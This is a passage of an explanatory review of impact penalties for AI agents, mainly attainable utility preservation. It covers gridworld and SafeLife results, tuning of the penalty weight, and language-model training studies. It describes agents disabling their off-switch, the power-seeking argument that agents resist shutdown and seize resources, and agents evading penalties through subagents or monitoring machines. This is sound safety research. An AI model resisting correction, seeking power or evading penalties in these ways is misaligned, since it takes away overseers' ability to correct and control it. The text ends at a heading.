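| Interference | Reach a goal square | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |

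Options, Damage and Correction test whether an agent avoids harm and leaves people able to correct it. Offset and Interference test for faults that a badly designed penalty can introduce.

The agent has 20 steps and earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. Completing the task without the side effect therefore scores 1, completing it with the side effect scores −1, and standing still scores 0. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0.

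Turner and colleagues drew 30 new random auxiliary functions for each trial. Nothing in these functions marked crates or people as important.

The experiments compared seven agents. One was an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty, and another was the version of AUP that learns only from experience. The other five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. Four of these were versions of AUP that differed only in their baseline or deviation measure. The fifth used relative reachability with an inaction baseline, and it counted only losses. In the table, "pass" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

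| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP, with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
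| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only full AUP passed all five tests. The agent with no penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had no penalty to lower by offsetting or interfering.

The Options and Damage gridworlds give the most direct evidence about random rewards. In both, the agent with no penalty caused the side effect, while all five versions of AUP avoided it, even though their auxiliary functions contained no information about what the designers wanted. Relative reachability avoided it too. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five gridworlds if it had a stepwise baseline and counted gains. The table therefore supports those two design choices, but it doesn't show that random reward functions work better than reachability.

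The experiments also show how these agents behave at suitable settings, which is a weaker result than showing that they behave reliably at any setting. The length of the simulated rollouts made no difference as long as they covered the relevant events.

### Why five functions were enough

In Options, AUP needed only about five random auxiliary reward functions to avoid the side effect. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated. They argued that they would otherwise have had to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

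The gridworld's small size partly explains this result. Options has only dozens of states, and many of them become unreachable once the crate is stuck in a corner. Suppose the agent loses half of its reachable states. If travel time doesn't matter, a random function loses value only when its highest-reward state is in the lost half, which has a probability of 1/2. The chance that none of five functions loses value is then about 3%. If the agent lost only a tenth of its reachable states, that chance would be 59% with five functions and 4% with 30.

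The number of random functions an agent needs therefore depends on the share of its states that the damage makes unreachable. A gridworld contains little besides the agent and a crate, so a random function over its states almost always depends on the crate. In a kitchen, most differences between states are trivial, and the values of five random functions might easily be unaffected by a broken vase.

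In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested the correlation more directly with 1,000 random objectives, which the agents learned only after ten steps. AUP did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of the objectives in Options and 49% in Damage. Its average advantage in Options was 15.6 points, about 6% of the maximum of 250. In Damage, the average was 1.2 points and the median was slightly below zero, so AUP made almost no difference for a typical random objective.

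Turner and colleagues also tried the designers' intended objective, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. AUP scored 472 points higher in Options and 495 higher in Damage. These margins are consistent with the ordinary agent losing 2 points on every later step, which would total 500.

Finally, they reversed the intended objective, so that the agent earned reward for causing the side effect. AUP could still cause the side effect after learning that this was the goal, so it scored only 2 points lower than the ordinary agent in Options and 20 lower in Damage. The AUP agent used 20 random functions and had not prepared for either objective, yet it remained able to achieve both. This is good evidence that the method preserves options in these two gridworlds, but the evidence that it helps with an arbitrary third objective is weaker, at least in Damage.

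### How SafeLife works

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test. In SafeLife, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A square block of four cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If the agent destroys two of them and moves away, the other two die too.

The agent earns points by building patterns on blue squares or by removing red cells, depending on the level. Most levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the reward but are often in the way. Some levels have spawners, which create yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns soon grow back if the agent disturbs them, but many green ones don't.

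To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley simulate how the level would have developed if the agent had never acted, and compare its green cells with those in the actual level. The score is an earth-mover distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one pattern into the other, so an agent that leaves every green cell alone scores 0. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1. Destroying a block of four cells therefore adds 4, which Turner and colleagues also use as a rule of thumb for disturbing a green pattern.

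Because levels with spawners develop differently each time, Wainwright and Eckersley average each case over 1,000 time steps. They use the score only for testing. If designers penalized changes to green cells during training, the agent would learn to protect those cells, but this wouldn't show that it could avoid side effects nobody had listed.

### Results on four tasks

In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues trained five kinds of agent:

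- PPO with no penalty;
- DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, also with no penalty;
- AUP with one auxiliary reward, the single number produced by an autoencoder;
- AUP with one auxiliary reward made from random pixel weights;
- PPO with a plain penalty for cells that differ from their starting state.

Each agent trained for five million steps, or six million on one task. For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels and repeated the training on each set, usually with five random seeds. They tuned their settings on only one of the four tasks, so AUP's results on the other three don't reflect task-specific tuning.

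The table compares AUP, using the autoencoder, with the PPO agent that had no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward | Plain penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects too, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
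| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, by between a quarter and nearly three quarters. It earned less reward than PPO only on the task with more green cells, where its episodes were also longer, at about 780 steps to PPO's 472. On the task with spawners, it did better than PPO in every respect, with episodes a third shorter. DQN eventually earned more reward than AUP on the first task but did very badly on the one with spawners.

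The version with random pixel weights was less successful. It made no difference when the task was to remove red cells. On the first task, it earned less reward than the autoencoder version and had about as many side effects as DQN. On the task with spawners, it matched the autoencoder version's reward and had about half as many side effects as PPO. (Elsewhere, the paper describes both it and DQN as doing "extremely poorly" on this task, which is inconsistent with these figures.) The choice of auxiliary reward evidently matters even when the reward is random.

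### Where a plain penalty did better

The plain penalty prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks. These tasks had no spawners, so most cells changed only if the agent changed them, and a penalty for changed cells was close to the hidden side-effect score. The agent with the plain penalty earned less reward because the penalty also discouraged harmless changes. The AUP agent received little penalty for moving a crate out of the way, since it could put the crate back later.

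In levels with spawners, a plain penalty counts changes the agent didn't cause. Wainwright and Eckersley had found the same problem when they tested such a penalty on 100 fixed levels for each task. When agents had to build patterns near spawners, their average performance fell from 48% of the maximum with no penalty to 3% with the heaviest penalty. When agents had to remove red cells near spawners, even the lightest penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns, relative to the number of cells at risk, from 0.09 to 0.91. The agents had learned to destroy yellow cells because this brought the level closer to its starting state.

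The penalty also failed when the agents only had to cross a level to the exit. Without the penalty, they reached the exit 64% of the time. A small penalty reduced this to 6.7% and did not make the agents safer.

These results show why the task near the spawners is the strongest evidence for AUP. A designer who knows that nothing else in the environment will change can do well with a much simpler penalty. AUP is more useful when the environment also changes on its own.

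However, the discount factor limits how much AUP penalizes delayed damage. The SafeLife agents used γ = 0.97, which gives a reward 100 steps away less than 5% of its full weight. Damage that takes that long to affect the auxiliary reward therefore adds very little to the penalty, even though some episodes lasted several hundred steps.

### The number of auxiliary rewards in SafeLife

A single auxiliary reward worked in a game with billions of states, which is surprising because the much smaller Options gridworld required about five. When Turner and colleagues varied the number of rewards on the first task, adding more made the results worse.

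| Auxiliary rewards | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four auxiliary rewards, the agent earned less than a third of the usual reward and caused almost as many side effects as the agent with no penalty. With eight, it caused few side effects but completed almost none of its task.

Turner and colleagues suspected that one reward was enough because destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility under most reward functions, so any one function is likely to reflect the damage. They had no explanation for the poor results with four and eight rewards, which contradicted their gridworld results.

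The test shows less about the number of goals than it seems. The encoder still produced only one number for each image, and every auxiliary reward was that number or a positive multiple of it, so all the rewards ranked outcomes in the same order. Adding rewards gave the agent more neural networks, each with its own errors, but no new goals to preserve.

Those errors may explain part of the result. The penalty uses absolute values, so errors in different networks do not cancel out. With one network, the errors are large for some actions and small for others. Averaged over eight networks, they may add nearly the same penalty to every action except the no-op, which has no penalty. This could explain why the agent stopped earning reward, but it doesn't explain the high side-effect score with four rewards.

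It is also hard to tell how much of the single reward's success came from preserving attainable utility and how much came from making the agent less active, because none of the five agents had a penalty of similar size that was unrelated to attainable utility. An example would be a fixed penalty for creating or destroying a cell.

### Training levels and new levels

Turner and colleagues scored the agents on the same levels they had trained on. An agent that replays eight levels for millions of steps can learn which green patterns to avoid in each, so its score doesn't show that it would avoid side effects on other levels. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used a stricter test, reporting side effects on levels that were not used in training. But its method is less general than AUP, because it learns from a side-effect signal that SafeLife provides.

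Another experiment by Turner and colleagues gives some idea of how well AUP generalises. They varied the number of training levels on the first task and, in one case, gave the agent a new level in every episode. The table compares AUP with a PPO agent that had no penalty and trained on the same number of levels.

| Training levels | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52% | 98% |
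| 16 | 65% | 80% |
| 32 | 73% | 76% |
| New level every episode | 78% | 81% |

The benefit shrinks as the variety of levels grows. With a new level every episode, AUP prevented only about a fifth of the side effects and lost about a fifth of the reward. An encoder that produced 16 numbers instead of one recovered almost all of the lost reward but left side effects at 78%. Turner and colleagues suggest that one number may not be enough to describe many different levels. The last row is a better guide than the headline figure of 27.8% for a designer whose agent will meet unfamiliar situations.

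Even with eight levels, AUP's side effects were 52% of PPO's in this experiment, compared with 27.8% in the main one, although the task and default settings were the same. The difference probably comes partly from the levels, since Turner and colleagues report that AUP's performance seems sensitive to which ones the random generator produces. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but AUP had fewer side effects than PPO at every number of levels and every encoder size they tried.

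### A penalty that speeds up learning

AUP earned more reward than PPO on two SafeLife tasks, even though a penalty should reduce the reward that an agent earns on its task, or at best leave it unchanged. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected such a trade-off.

This is possible because PPO hadn't found the best policy, so there was still more reward to earn. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty acted as a shaping reward, an additional signal that helps an agent learn its task. On the first task, PPO took two million steps to reach a stable level of reward. AUP started training on the task at step 1.1 million and caught up by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps on the task.

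Shaping rewards usually require knowledge of the task, but this one used none. If the explanation is right, AUP's higher reward comes partly from PPO's weaknesses as a learning algorithm, and a better algorithm might reveal a drawback of AUP that did not show up in these experiments.

In a later note on Turner and colleagues' SafeLife paper, Turner called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. On this view, reward is a signal that changes a neural network during training, and the network may not end up pursuing it. The gridworld agents that plan with a perfect model do choose actions by calculating the penalty. The SafeLife agents are networks that became less destructive after training with a penalty, but this doesn't establish that they would weigh their options in the same way in a new environment.

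### Tests since 2020

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the SafeLife results or tested random auxiliary rewards in a larger environment. Turner's 2022 thesis includes the gridworld and SafeLife experiments and the test with 1,000 random objectives, but no experiments in larger environments. The test with 1,000 objectives used gridworlds again because SafeLife is too large for the exact calculations the test requires.

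*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) uses SafeLife to study how common performance metrics relate to safety in PPO and DQN agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula to language-model agents, but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from evaluators.

The closest thing to a new test of random rewards is a small gridworld experiment in the 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. An agent has to reach a goal in a seven-by-five grid and can take a shorter route by smashing a large water vat. The penalty is calculated using random reward functions, as in AUP, but counts only losses. In the simplest level, 3.8% of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% survived with it. In a harder level, the penalty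 raised survival only from about 50% to 67%.

Another level had a person trapped inside the vat. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat because it was in the way, which freed the person 98.7% of the time. With the penalty, the agent walked around the vat and freed the person only 0.3% of the time. The researchers then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which they estimated by applying the same random functions to the person's position instead of the agent's. With both the penalty and this reward, the agent freed the person 99.8% of the time and left 99.2% of vats intact in the simplest level, where nobody was trapped.

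## How heavily to weigh the penalty

Designers can draw auxiliary reward functions at random, but they have to choose the penalty weight λ carefully. The weight sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a change in its abilities. If λ is too low, the agent causes damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing.

### What λ stands for

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think the primary reward function might be. Designers who trusted it completely would set λ to zero. But λ can't measure only this belief, because designers who rescale the primary reward must also rescale λ, even though their opinion of the reward function hasn't changed. Lindner and colleagues note that λ must in general also convert units of penalty into units of reward.

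They offer another interpretation, in which λ is the price of an implied constraint. In the earlier example of a robot with a vase on its way to a door, the robot has three plans:

| Plan | Task value | Total penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.656 | 0.24 |
| Go through the vase | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Designers could set a limit on the total penalty instead of a weight. With any limit from 0.24 up to 0.63, the detour is the best permitted plan. The robot also takes the detour with any weight λ between 0.39 and 2.76. Either method can therefore produce the same behaviour, but designers may find the limit easier to state.

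The 2022 model of an assistant that learns its objective at a random time suggests a third meaning, in which λ depends on how soon the correction will come. The corresponding weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of learning the objective at each step. The weight is 0.11 if the assistant expects to wait ten steps and 0.01 if it expects to wait a hundred.

### Damage at one end, inaction at the other

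In the Options gridworld, where a crate can get stuck in a corner, Turner and colleagues found that the side effect returned when the penalty weight λ was small. When λ was large, the agent stopped completing its task. The formula gives the exact value of λ at which this happens.

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't collect any auxiliary reward after that, so all its auxiliary Q-values for this action are zero. Such an action has a penalty equal to the scaling term, so it costs exactly λ whichever random functions the designers drew. The reward for reaching the goal is therefore

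R_AUP = 1 − λ.

At the default λ of 0.67, reaching the goal is worth 0.33. When λ is above 1, its value is negative, while the no-op has no penalty, so the agent never finishes.

The threshold of λ = 1 arises because reaching the goal ends the episode, so success is penalized as a total loss of ability. The robot in the door example keeps working up to λ = 2.76 because it still has all its abilities when it reaches the door. A value of 1 is therefore not a natural limit for other tasks.

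In the Correction gridworld, the version of AUP that learns only from experience disabled its off-switch unless λ was above 1. The agent has to disable the switch to reach the goal, and at that weight the penalty makes the goal not worth reaching, so the agent stays safe but doesn't complete its task.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tried final values of λ above the default of 0.1. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values. The SafeLife formula has no scaling term, so the 1 − λ calculation doesn't apply, and they could find the threshold only by experiment.

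Other kinds of penalty can also be weighted too lightly or too heavily. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) penalizes a language model in training when the estimate of its reward is uncertain. A weight of 10 worked best. A weight of 0 gave roughly the same results as a standard reward model, and a weight of 50 kept the language model from learning a stable strategy. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 made every response safe, but many became much less helpful.

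The penalty's weight still needs tuning after its units are standardised. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen features of their environment and penalises changes to the others. It divides each change by the largest possible change in that feature, but uses a weight of 10 for two of its algorithms and 2 for a third.

### Starting high and lowering λ

The usual advice is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues recommend this to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. It works for the door robot. If the designers start at 8 and keep halving λ, the robot stays put at 8 and 4, then takes the detour at 2.

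Suppose arriving late matters more, so the detour is worth only 0.35, and its penalty is unchanged. The robot then takes the detour only if λ is between about 1.17 and 1.47. Designers who start with λ at 8 and keep halving it see the robot stay put at 2 and break the vase at 1, missing the range that works. If the detour is worth 0.25, no λ makes the robot take it. The robot breaks the vase at any value below 1.28 and stays put at any value above it, even though a limit on the total penalty would still make the detour the best of the three plans.

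*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) raised this worry before AUP existed. Its AI maximises a task score minus a weighted penalty for its impact on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine designers lowering the weight a million times while the AI does nothing. The next reduction then skips the safe range and makes the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that other common ways of tuning such a weight can also skip the safe range.

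Smaller steps would help if a safe range exists, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it always does. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. If the AI does anything noticeable, people may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy and future AI research. Any useful action might then count as a large impact. AUP is less exposed to this problem because it measures changes in the agent's own abilities, usually compared with doing nothing for one step. Public reaction would affect the penalty only if it changed what the agent could achieve.

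Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty instead of relying on a lower weight. For example, the AI could send a message whose contents don't count as impact, although the message could still be dangerous. In another of their schemes, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. One coordinate alone wouldn't deflect the asteroid, so neither AI is penalized for deflecting it.

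Tuning λ also fails when the penalty measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste. A high λ keeps the plant closed, and a lower one lets it open but doesn't stop it from releasing toxic waste.

### When a safe range must exist

Turner replied to the worry about a tiny safe range by working out conditions that guarantee a wide one. Suppose that task scores run from 0 to 1, doing nothing has a score and an impact of 0, and the agent picks the plan with the highest score minus λ times its impact. Suppose also that:

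- every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10;
- some acceptable plan has an impact of at most 1;
- that plan scores at least 0.3 more than any plan that isn't good enough.

A catastrophe can score at most 1, so after the penalty it is worth at most 1 − 10λ. This is less than the value of doing nothing whenever λ is above 0.1. The acceptable plan beats every inadequate plan when λ is below 0.3, because its penalty is then smaller than its lead of 0.3. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore produces an acceptable plan. The top of this range is three times the bottom, so designers who start above it and keep halving λ will reach a value inside it. Designers who know these numbers in advance can choose a suitable λ on the first try.

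In general, the top of the range is at least

(smallest catastrophic impact ÷ acceptable plan's impact) × (acceptable plan's lead in score)

times the bottom. If this product is 1 or less, the argument guarantees nothing.

The result holds only if the task score is bounded and the designers start with a high enough λ. Turner suggests choosing the starting value, and the size of each change, by reference to a small known impact, such as that of making one paperclip. The biggest assumption is that the impact measure gives every catastrophe a much higher number than at least one acceptable plan. If it does, the result resolves the worry about skipping the safe range, but not Armstrong and Levinstein's doubt about whether a useful low-impact plan exists, because it assumes that one does.

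Designers can also keep adjusting λ after deployment. Overman and Bayati raise it after observed losses and lower it otherwise, so some harm has to occur before the agent becomes more cautious.

### Penalties in language-model training

The two recent papers below, on language-model agents, give more evidence about how penalties behave in training. Both penalize violations or harms that the designers specified rather than lost attainable utility, so they don't test AUP.

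*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks that had rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. A program checked every action, subtracting a penalty from the reward for breaking a rule and adding a credit for fulfilling one. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the penalties and credits as well broke no rules in nearly all episodes, and their success rate remained high.

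On TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agents took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they hadn't become passive. However, the model was too weak for most of the tasks and completed about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it.

Li and Shi also trained a larger model to prove theorems using a penalty with no outcome reward, which is equivalent to an infinitely large λ. Success fell to zero on all three random seeds. They call this the inaction trap, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to stop acting. Adding credit for good steps prevented this on only one of the three seeds. They advise designers to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive and to penalize specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, since an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps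 at all.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied a case where increasing the penalty, the usual remedy, hardly worked. Their agents carry out harmless requests in a simulated business environment, and about one episode in eight contains a hidden hazard. An agent can check for the hazard first, but checking slightly reduces its reward.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task, standardises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and reinforces the attempts that score above average. Suppose seven attempts score 1 and an eighth causes harm and scores −P. After standardising, the harmful attempt scores −√7, or about −2.65, and the others score 0.38, whatever the value of P. A penalty of 80 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 10.

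Standardising also magnifies the reward lost by checking. If no hazard appears and half of the attempts include a check, the attempts without a check score 1 and those with a check score −1, however small the loss was. Training on groups in which nothing goes wrong therefore keeps discouraging the check, and a larger penalty for harm does not change this.

The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

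| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO, adaptive weight | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Even with eight times the penalty, the trained agents were more harmful than the untrained ones. The adaptive weight treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier that rises for as long as the agent exceeds a limit on harm. It made little difference on the first benchmark. On the second, it reduced harm for two of the three models, but all three still caused harm in more than two thirds of the hazardous episodes.

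TAP changes how the training method combines the scores instead of changing the penalty. It gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its standardised score falls. In the example of eight attempts, the harmful one would get about 98% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

Li and Shi's penalties probably worked because they applied to every forbidden action, whether or not it led to harm, and because training standardized them separately from the outcome reward. Dong and colleagues' penalty applied only when a rare hazard was present. If AUP's Q-values included the risk, it would be closer to Li and Shi's approach, since it would penalize the expected loss on every attempt. But designers who trained an AUP agent with GRPO couldn't assume doubling λ would double the penalty's influence.

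### Ranking aims instead of trading them off

Designers can also avoid the trade-off by ranking the agent's aims in strict order. Nayebi's 2025 proposal for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown, maximises

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the terms are the five objectives listed earlier, from deference (U₁) down to low impact (U₄) and the task (U₅). The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅. The low-impact term resembles AUP's penalty:

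U₄ = −(1/k) × (|E[u₁ | b] − E[u₁ | b′]| + … + |E[uₖ | b] − E[uₖ | b′]|).

Here b and b′ are the agent's beliefs about the state of the world before and after its action, and u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary functions with values between 0 and 1. Each function scores the state itself, so the term tracks attainable utility only if designers choose functions that measure it.

A weighted sum normally allows trade-offs, but large enough gaps between the weights prevent them. If the task score lies between −B and B and the smallest possible non-zero impact is c, Nayebi requires

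α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. Even the smallest impact then lowers U by more than 2α₅, the most the agent could gain by going from the worst task score to the best. Two similar conditions protect truthfulness and deference. In effect, the ranking sets λ so high that no task reward can make up for any impact.

This protection has several drawbacks. The task reward must be bounded, and designers must know the smallest non-zero impact, which may not exist in a world that changes continuously. They must set the gaps by hand, and Nayebi leaves automatic calibration to future work. Because deference ranks first, the agent always waits for human approval before it acts. Strict ranking can also make the agent inactive again. If the auxiliary functions measured the door robot's attainable utilities, every step would have some impact, and a robot that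 ranked low impact above its task would never leave its starting place.

Nayebi extends the guarantee from one round to many, but the conditions for this are very restrictive. One of them is

cα₄ − 2Bα₅ > (2γ/(1 − γ)) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

The left side is less than α₄, because c is at most 1. The sum in the last bracket is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. If the smallest impact is 0.01, γ must be below about 0.00125. Even at γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away has only about 1% of its full weight, so the theorem covers only agents that barely look beyond their next action.

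## Power-seeking and the subagent counterexample

The agents in the gridworld and SafeLife experiments couldn't build factories or copy themselves. Turner hoped that AUP would also restrain agents that can do these things by penalizing them for gaining power, and argued for this in a series of essays completed in 2020. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, replied with a counterexample in which the agent escapes the penalty by building a second agent, called a subagent.

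### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly everyone, whatever they want. The catastrophic convergence conjecture is that unaligned goals, meaning goals that don't match what people want, tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophes, because those policies seek power. For example, an AI that maximises paperclips resists shutdown and takes over land, energy and factories because it can then make more paperclips. People then lose the use of those resources.

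Turner bases the conjecture on two claims. The first is that people keep reasonably good long-term prospects as long as they control the future. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if doing so helps its own goal. Turner sets aside goals that value harm for its own sake, and considers a single capable AI, not the combined effects of many.

If catastrophes come from power-seeking, an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. Designers could then ask an agent to make paperclips without gaining power, and wouldn't have to describe human values. Turner expects such an agent to make its existing production a little more efficient instead of building many factories. The same limit would apply to a well-meaning agent, so designers couldn't ask it to stop dangerous AIs if that required a lot of power.

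The conjecture's "tend to" allows exceptions, so it doesn't establish that an agent without power-seeking incentives is safe. That would require catastrophes to have no other cause, which Krakovna doubted because a capable AI could do enormous harm without gaining any power. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, gave a penalty that correctly captured gains in power an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. Together, these figures give about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and such a penalty works. Turner gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

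### What the power-seeking theorems show

Part of the support for the conjecture comes from mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s)),

where the average covers a range of reward functions. This is average attainable utility without the reward for the current state, rescaled so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In the earlier example of a hall between two rooms with locking doors, the hall has a power of 2/3 and each room has a power of 1/2.

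"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle rewards among states. Suppose an agent must choose one of four states, including shutdown, and stay there forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18.

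The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI is likely to disempower humanity. That conclusion requires agents to want power so much that they would accept a catastrophe to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

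Thorstad first objects that the theorems concern a different kind of power. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. An agent can prefer to keep its options open without preferring to seize everything. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

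The second objection uses an imaginary network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If 97 such states replaced the single shutdown state in the example above, one of them would get the highest reward in 97% of assignments. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so designers could neutralise the threat by offering Dreamland as an option. If a sophisticated agent would regard the 97 states as much the same as shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

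Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of bad options doesn't make any of them likely. Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, though designers don't assign rewards by shuffling them.

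This last point seems right, since a count of reward functions isn't a probability until someone explains how training selects among them. Thorstad's evidence that training selects well is weaker. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This shows that the model can state the objection, but it doesn't show how a more capable agent would act.

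The criticism challenges the need for a power penalty more than the inference behind it. That inference requires catastrophes to come from power-seeking, which could be true even if few agents seek power. But the first objection also applies to the penalty. If the formal definition of power includes harmless competence, the penalty will restrain an agent that gets better at saving whales.

### Using the agent's own reward

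Turner first considered a single auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for each step on which the agent is switched on. This seems a good proxy for power because an agent usually needs to survive to do anything else. But a very capable agent might build a machine that monitors it and steps in whenever it tries to maximise its survival, keeping its chances of survival at their original level. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same while its ability to pursue the primary reward rose enormously.

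Turner's revised penalty makes four changes:

- It uses the primary reward function as the auxiliary one, because agents seek power to achieve their own goals.
- It leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can earn reward now without a penalty for it.
- It counts only gains, so the agent isn't penalized for settling for a modest plan.
- It divides by the cost of doing nothing for one step. The original scaling term grows with the agent's power, which makes further gains look small.

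The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Each V is an optimal value under the primary reward, averaged over possible next states if the outcome is random. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is zero, and the agent does nothing.

With the primary reward function, measured and useful ability are identical, so the same gap between them can't arise. The agent maximises the primary reward minus a penalty, which can never exceed the primary reward alone. Turner therefore argued that limiting the agent's ability to earn the primary reward also limits its ability to earn the penalised reward.

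In the earlier example, the robot is three steps from its door with a vase in its path. With γ = 0.9, the first step of the straight path raises V to 0.9, while doing nothing would leave it at 0.81, a difference of 0.09. Doing nothing would also reduce the robot's discounted reward by 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.09/0.081 ≈ 1.11, multiplied by λ. The second step has the same penalty. The last step has none, because the robot collects its reward and has nothing further to gain.

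| Plan | Task value | Total discounted penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.656 | 2.71 |
| Go through the vase | 0.81 | 2.11 |

The detour is worth less and has a larger penalty, so no value of λ makes the robot take it. It breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.38 and stays put if λ is higher.

The 1.11 is 1/γ, regardless of the size of the gain. If neither the best action nor the no-op gives any immediate reward, V(s) is γ times V(after a) and Q(s, ∅) is γ times V(after ∅), so the ratio is always 1/γ. A step towards a door therefore incurs the same penalty as a step towards world domination, if each is the best step available.

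### Objections from Krakovna and Shah

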